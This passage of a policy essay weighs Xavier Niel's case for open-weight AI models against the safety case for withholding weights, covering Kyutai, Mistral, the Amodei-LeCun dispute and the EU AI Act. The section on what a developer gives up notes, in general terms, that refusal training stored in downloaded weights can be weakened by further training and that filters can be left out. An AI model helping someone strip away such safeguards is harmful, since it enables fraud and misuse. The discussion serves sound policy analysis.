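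In May 2026 Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre, launched a second non-profit laboratory, KE:SAI, which works on AI for machines that act in the physical world, such as robots and cars. Cyber Valley's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026) promises "a fully open technology stack" and argues that sharing models set off rapid progress in other parts of AI but has not yet done so in this one. Kyutai is providing the initial money, according to the Tübingen AI Center. A Franco-German laboratory that publishes its work is close to what Niel has been asking for, although "fully open" will mean little until it is clear whether KE:SAI's researchers publish their training data.

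Kyutai Transfer, the commercial subsidiary that opened in the summer of 2026, may make Kyutai's commitment to publish harder to keep. Musset (2026) reports in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d'IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial* that the subsidiary can also set up new ventures and buy stakes in them, and compares Kyutai with OpenAI, which also began as a non-profit and added a business. Kyutai rejects the comparison and says the income will help sustain the research. But a carmaker that pays for a better voice system may not want its rivals to download it, so Kyutai will probably lose some customers because of its pledge to publish even joint work.

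### Mistral's open and closed models

Niel's investment in Mistral is harder to reconcile with a call for open models. Mistral began by releasing the weights of Mistral 7B in September 2023 and Mixtral that December, both under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In February 2024 it kept the weights of its flagship, Mistral Large, private and sold access to the model through its own service and Microsoft's cloud. Anyone could download the successor, Mistral Large 2, but businesses had to buy a separate licence to use it commercially. In 2025 Mistral kept Mistral Medium 3 closed while releasing smaller models under Apache 2.0, and that December it released the weights of Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 too.

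The insurer in Lyon could therefore keep its own copy of Mistral Large 3, but with Mistral Medium 3 it would depend on Mistral much as it would on an American supplier.

Niel does not appear to have commented publicly on the difference. Mistral has an obvious commercial reason to keep some models closed, since it needs something to sell to pay for training, and income from closed models can help fund open ones. Nothing Niel has said suggests that he made openness a condition of his investment. When he called for open models in 2023, he was launching a donor-funded non-profit, and he may think that a company with shareholders should decide for itself which weights to release.

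## How do his arguments compare with the safety case against releasing weights?

People who object to publishing weights are mostly concerned with models far more capable than Moshi, and Niel has invested in Mistral, which now builds such models. In October 2026 Mistral unveiled Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* (Lellouche, 2026). That is ten thousand times as many as Pocket TTS, Kyutai's small speech model, which has 100 million. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a good reason for publishing Pocket TTS may not be good enough for Mistral Large 4.

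### What a developer gives up

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, accepts that open-weight models help researchers and companies that have little money. It also warns that developers cannot recall released weights, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace when people run a model on their own machines.

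Suppose a fraudster wants to send thousands of convincing messages in the name of Free's billing department. If he rents a closed model, its owner may notice the pattern, close his account and change the model so that the next fraudster gets less help. If he downloads an open-weight model, the developer doesn't know he exists. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and the fraudster can weaken it with further training. He can also leave out any separate filter that came with the model. If the developer releases a corrected version, he can keep using the old one.

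Mistakes are therefore harder to correct. Developers test their models before release, but users often discover abilities that the testers missed. The owner of a closed model can then withdraw it, while the publisher of an open one can only ask people to stop using it. Even if open and closed models were equally likely to turn out dangerous, a developer would need to be more confident that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before selling access to it.

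### Replies from supporters of open weights

Many supporters of open weights think a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. This is easy to judge for Kyutai's voice cloning, which gave fraudsters little new ability because several other systems could already imitate a voice.

However, a model can add to the harm by making existing crimes faster and cheaper, even if it makes no new ones possible. A small accountancy firm that was never worth a week of a skilled hacker's time may become a worthwhile target if a machine can attack it in a few minutes. The reply also works poorly for a long series of small advances. If every developer compares its new model with last month's open models, each release looks nearly harmless, but after two years anyone can download a model that nobody would have agreed to publish in a single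 step.

Another reply is that the most capable models are closed, so new dangers should appear in them first and give everyone else some warning. But by late 2026 that warning period was short. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had approached the performance of the best American models in July at a fraction of the cost. Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output, could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the Americans.

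A gap of a few months may be enough for a software company to fix a flaw that a closed model has found, but it is much too short to develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people. The gap therefore offers very little reassurance about biological weapons.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This probably does little to prevent cyberattacks, because a model that learns to write good software also learns much of what it needs to attack software. It should work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and ordinary users rarely need it, but someone who has the removed material can still try to train the model on it.

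Finally, defenders can download models too. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026) presented Mistral's latest model, released for download on 29 October, as giving companies more control over their cybersecurity. A bank can use such a model to look for flaws in its own code without sending that code to anyone, and academics can use the weights to run experiments that a closed developer would never allow. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between fields. The answer also depends on whether defenders fix the flaws they find, since a better free model won't help a hospital that hasn't updated its computers for years.

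### Amodei, LeCun and Mensch

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. Parts of the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* (2026) reported that they argued open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that places open weights in the open-source tradition of building on existing technology, much as Niel did when he compared Kyutai with Linux. Many of the signatories had something to gain. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that Nvidia, for example, profits from every additional model that needs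 its chips.

Anthropic did not sign. In his post of 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights, and he described models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he thought it didn't matter whether that government published the weights. He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as their developers intended. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones in these areas, for the reasons Bengio's group gave. But he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

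He wanted mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. He thought tests should determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on safer ways to train them. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology as an example. He "subtly undermined" the letter while opposing a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

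Mensch had already attacked this sort of proposal on 10 June, when he accused American competitors of "marketing of fear" and said that their calls for regulation would "solidify monopolies" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). On the same day, Amodei proposed compulsory outside audits and a government power to block dangerous models, which he compared to unsafe aeroplanes (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objected that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation (*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

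By late September, Mensch's criticism had changed. According to *Le grand coup de Mistral* (Rakt, 2026), he spoke of negligence by some competitors when discussing the American safety debate with CNBC. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is mostly marketing, because negligence matters only if there is a real danger.

LeCun goes further than Mensch. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated". He thought it more dangerous to let a handful of American and Chinese companies decide what information reaches everyone else, and he compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).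 But he accepts some precautions. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said at VivaTech, according to TechCentral.ie (*LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, 2026).

On 22 November LeCun replied to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Amodei warned that nobody can monitor or take back published weights. LeCun wrote that since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist'*). Le Monde Informatique (2026), in *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d'Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d'IA*, reports the accusation alongside Amodei's July post, which opposes a ban.

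LeCun has a point about GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version of that language model for nine months over fears of misuse that look exaggerated today. But one premature warning doesn't show that later warnings are wrong. The comparison with printing also leaves out that a model can carry out tasks as well as convey information. In the same keynote LeCun said that language models were truly inventive only in mathematics and coding, and coding is the skill that matters most in a cyberattack.

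Arguments about motive don't favor either side. Anthropic would gain if regulation slowed its open competitors, while Mensch and LeCun, both of whose companies Niel has backed, would gain if governments left open models alone. These interests have no bearing on whether released weights can be recalled. A better objection to Amodei is that compulsory testing could become a ban in practice. Perhaps no capable open-weight model would pass a test that required its safeguards to survive determined retraining, but a test that ignored retraining would miss the main difference between open and closed models. Amodei's post doesn't explain where he would set the standard.

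### Regulating uses or models

Europeans argued over a similar question when Niel launched Kyutai. On 17 November 2023, Macron told the audience by video that the EU's AI Act, then in its final negotiations, should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). French Tech Journal reported that Schmidt, at the same event, called the EU's regulatory structure "weird" and said it made "no sense".

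Macron's principle works well when the model's user is identifiable. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has an insurer, and inspectors can visit it. A rule about uses also covers a scammer who impersonates Free's billing department, but it can't be enforced against him until he is caught. If a model could help a small group cause an epidemic, punishing the group afterwards would be a poor substitute for withholding the model.

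Other Europeans wanted rules for the models themselves. Ten days after Macron's speech, contributors to Le Monde (2023) warned that such models could bring a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs steering the law, told Le Monde (2023) in October that voluntary commitments were not enough. He also suspected large companies of talking about distant existential risks to distract from immediate problems. He shared some of Mensch's later suspicion but still wanted binding rules.

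The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both AI models and their uses. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must normally prepare technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirement if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, but the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

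The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The rules do not forbid publishing the weights.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model that used a trillion parameters on every token would cross the threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which is not much text by current standards. But many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time, so Mistral Large 4's size alone doesn't show whether it crosses the threshold. Pocket TTS is far below it. The Act already separates small open models from the most powerful ones, roughly as Amodei proposes, although computing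 power is a crude substitute for testing what a model can do.

### What Niel has said about AI risk

Niel has said very little in public about the safety case against releasing weights. Le Grand Continent introduced its September 2026 interview with him by writing that he "refuses to believe the prophecies of Silicon Valley". The phrase is the journalists', and it could refer to predictions of human extinction, of mass unemployment or of machines that soon surpass people at everything. Someone could reject any one of these and still worry about cyberattacks. In his long 2025 interview with Walt, he discussed Europe's lack of ambition and its reliance on American technology, but the published article contains nothing from him about AI safety.

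The dangers Niel has named differ from those in the safety case. His 2023 complaint about American and Chinese algorithms for French children, which Verdict quoted, was about values and data. He doesn't appear to have endorsed either LeCun's "zero concerns" about extinction or Mensch's charge about marketing. He chose LeCun as a scientific adviser and later backed his company, but investors often disagree with the people they fund, so this doesn't show that he shares LeCun's views.

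### Where openness and safety conflict

Niel's argument about innovation is the easiest to reconcile with the safety case, because it depends mostly on papers and code. If Kyutai trained a dangerous model, it could publish most of its methods and keep the weights private. A rich competitor might still rebuild the model from the paper, but a lone fraudster couldn't afford to. Small teams would lose the most from this compromise, because a university group that can't pay for a large training run needs the weights, and access on the developer's terms would be a poor substitute.

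For small speech models, Niel's arguments hardly conflict with the safety case. Pocket TTS can help fraudsters imitate voices, but fraudsters already had other tools, and Kyutai's speech models also give a voice to people with ALS. Compulsory testing of the kind Amodei describes probably wouldn't affect Kyutai for now, since he spoke favourably of industry proposals that exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. That fits Niel's belief in modest budgets. However, Kyutai's declared aim is to build artificial general intelligence and make it available to all. If it succeeded, it would have the sort of model that worries Amodei, and Niel hasn't said whether he would still want it to publish the weights.

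Niel's argument about dependence conflicts most sharply with the safety case. Nobody can disable a downloaded copy of a model, which protects the insurer in Lyon from an American shutdown but also prevents the police from shutting down a criminal's copy. The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 also gives Europeans reason to distrust an emergency switch in Washington. That same month, Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, which could be used for trade policy as easily as for safety. A European testing agency would ease that fear, but it could act only before a model's release.

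Withholding the strongest weights would also hurt some countries more than others. Groupe d'études géopolitiques argued that most countries cannot sensibly build all their own chips, data centres and models, but that open AI still gives them a share of the benefits. LeCun has proposed that they train a common model through his Project Tapestry, in which each participant would keep its data at home and exchange only parameters with the others. If that worked, it would address much of Niel's worry about dependence, but it would also spread a powerful model across many countries, with no single owner to decide whether it was safe to publish.

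A developer could instead give copies of a dangerous model's weights to selected hospitals, insurers and public bodies under contract. These customers could keep using the model if the developer suddenly cut off access, and the fraudster couldn't get the weights unless a copy leaked. This would meet most of Niel's stated concerns about sovereignty without making the model open. He hasn't said whether he would accept it, or who should decide which customers qualify.

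On trust, both sides want people outside the company to test the model, but they disagree about when. Publishing the weights lets anyone look for faults, but only once everyone, including criminals, has the model. If a researcher then finds that a homework assistant gives dangerous answers to certain questions, she can warn the education ministry, which can replace its copy, but she can't make every school that downloaded the model do the same. For a capable model, it would be safer to give independent testers the weights first, publish their results, and release the model only if it passes. Niel's praise for transparency in European AI is compatible with testing before release, but he hasn't said what should happen to a model that fails.
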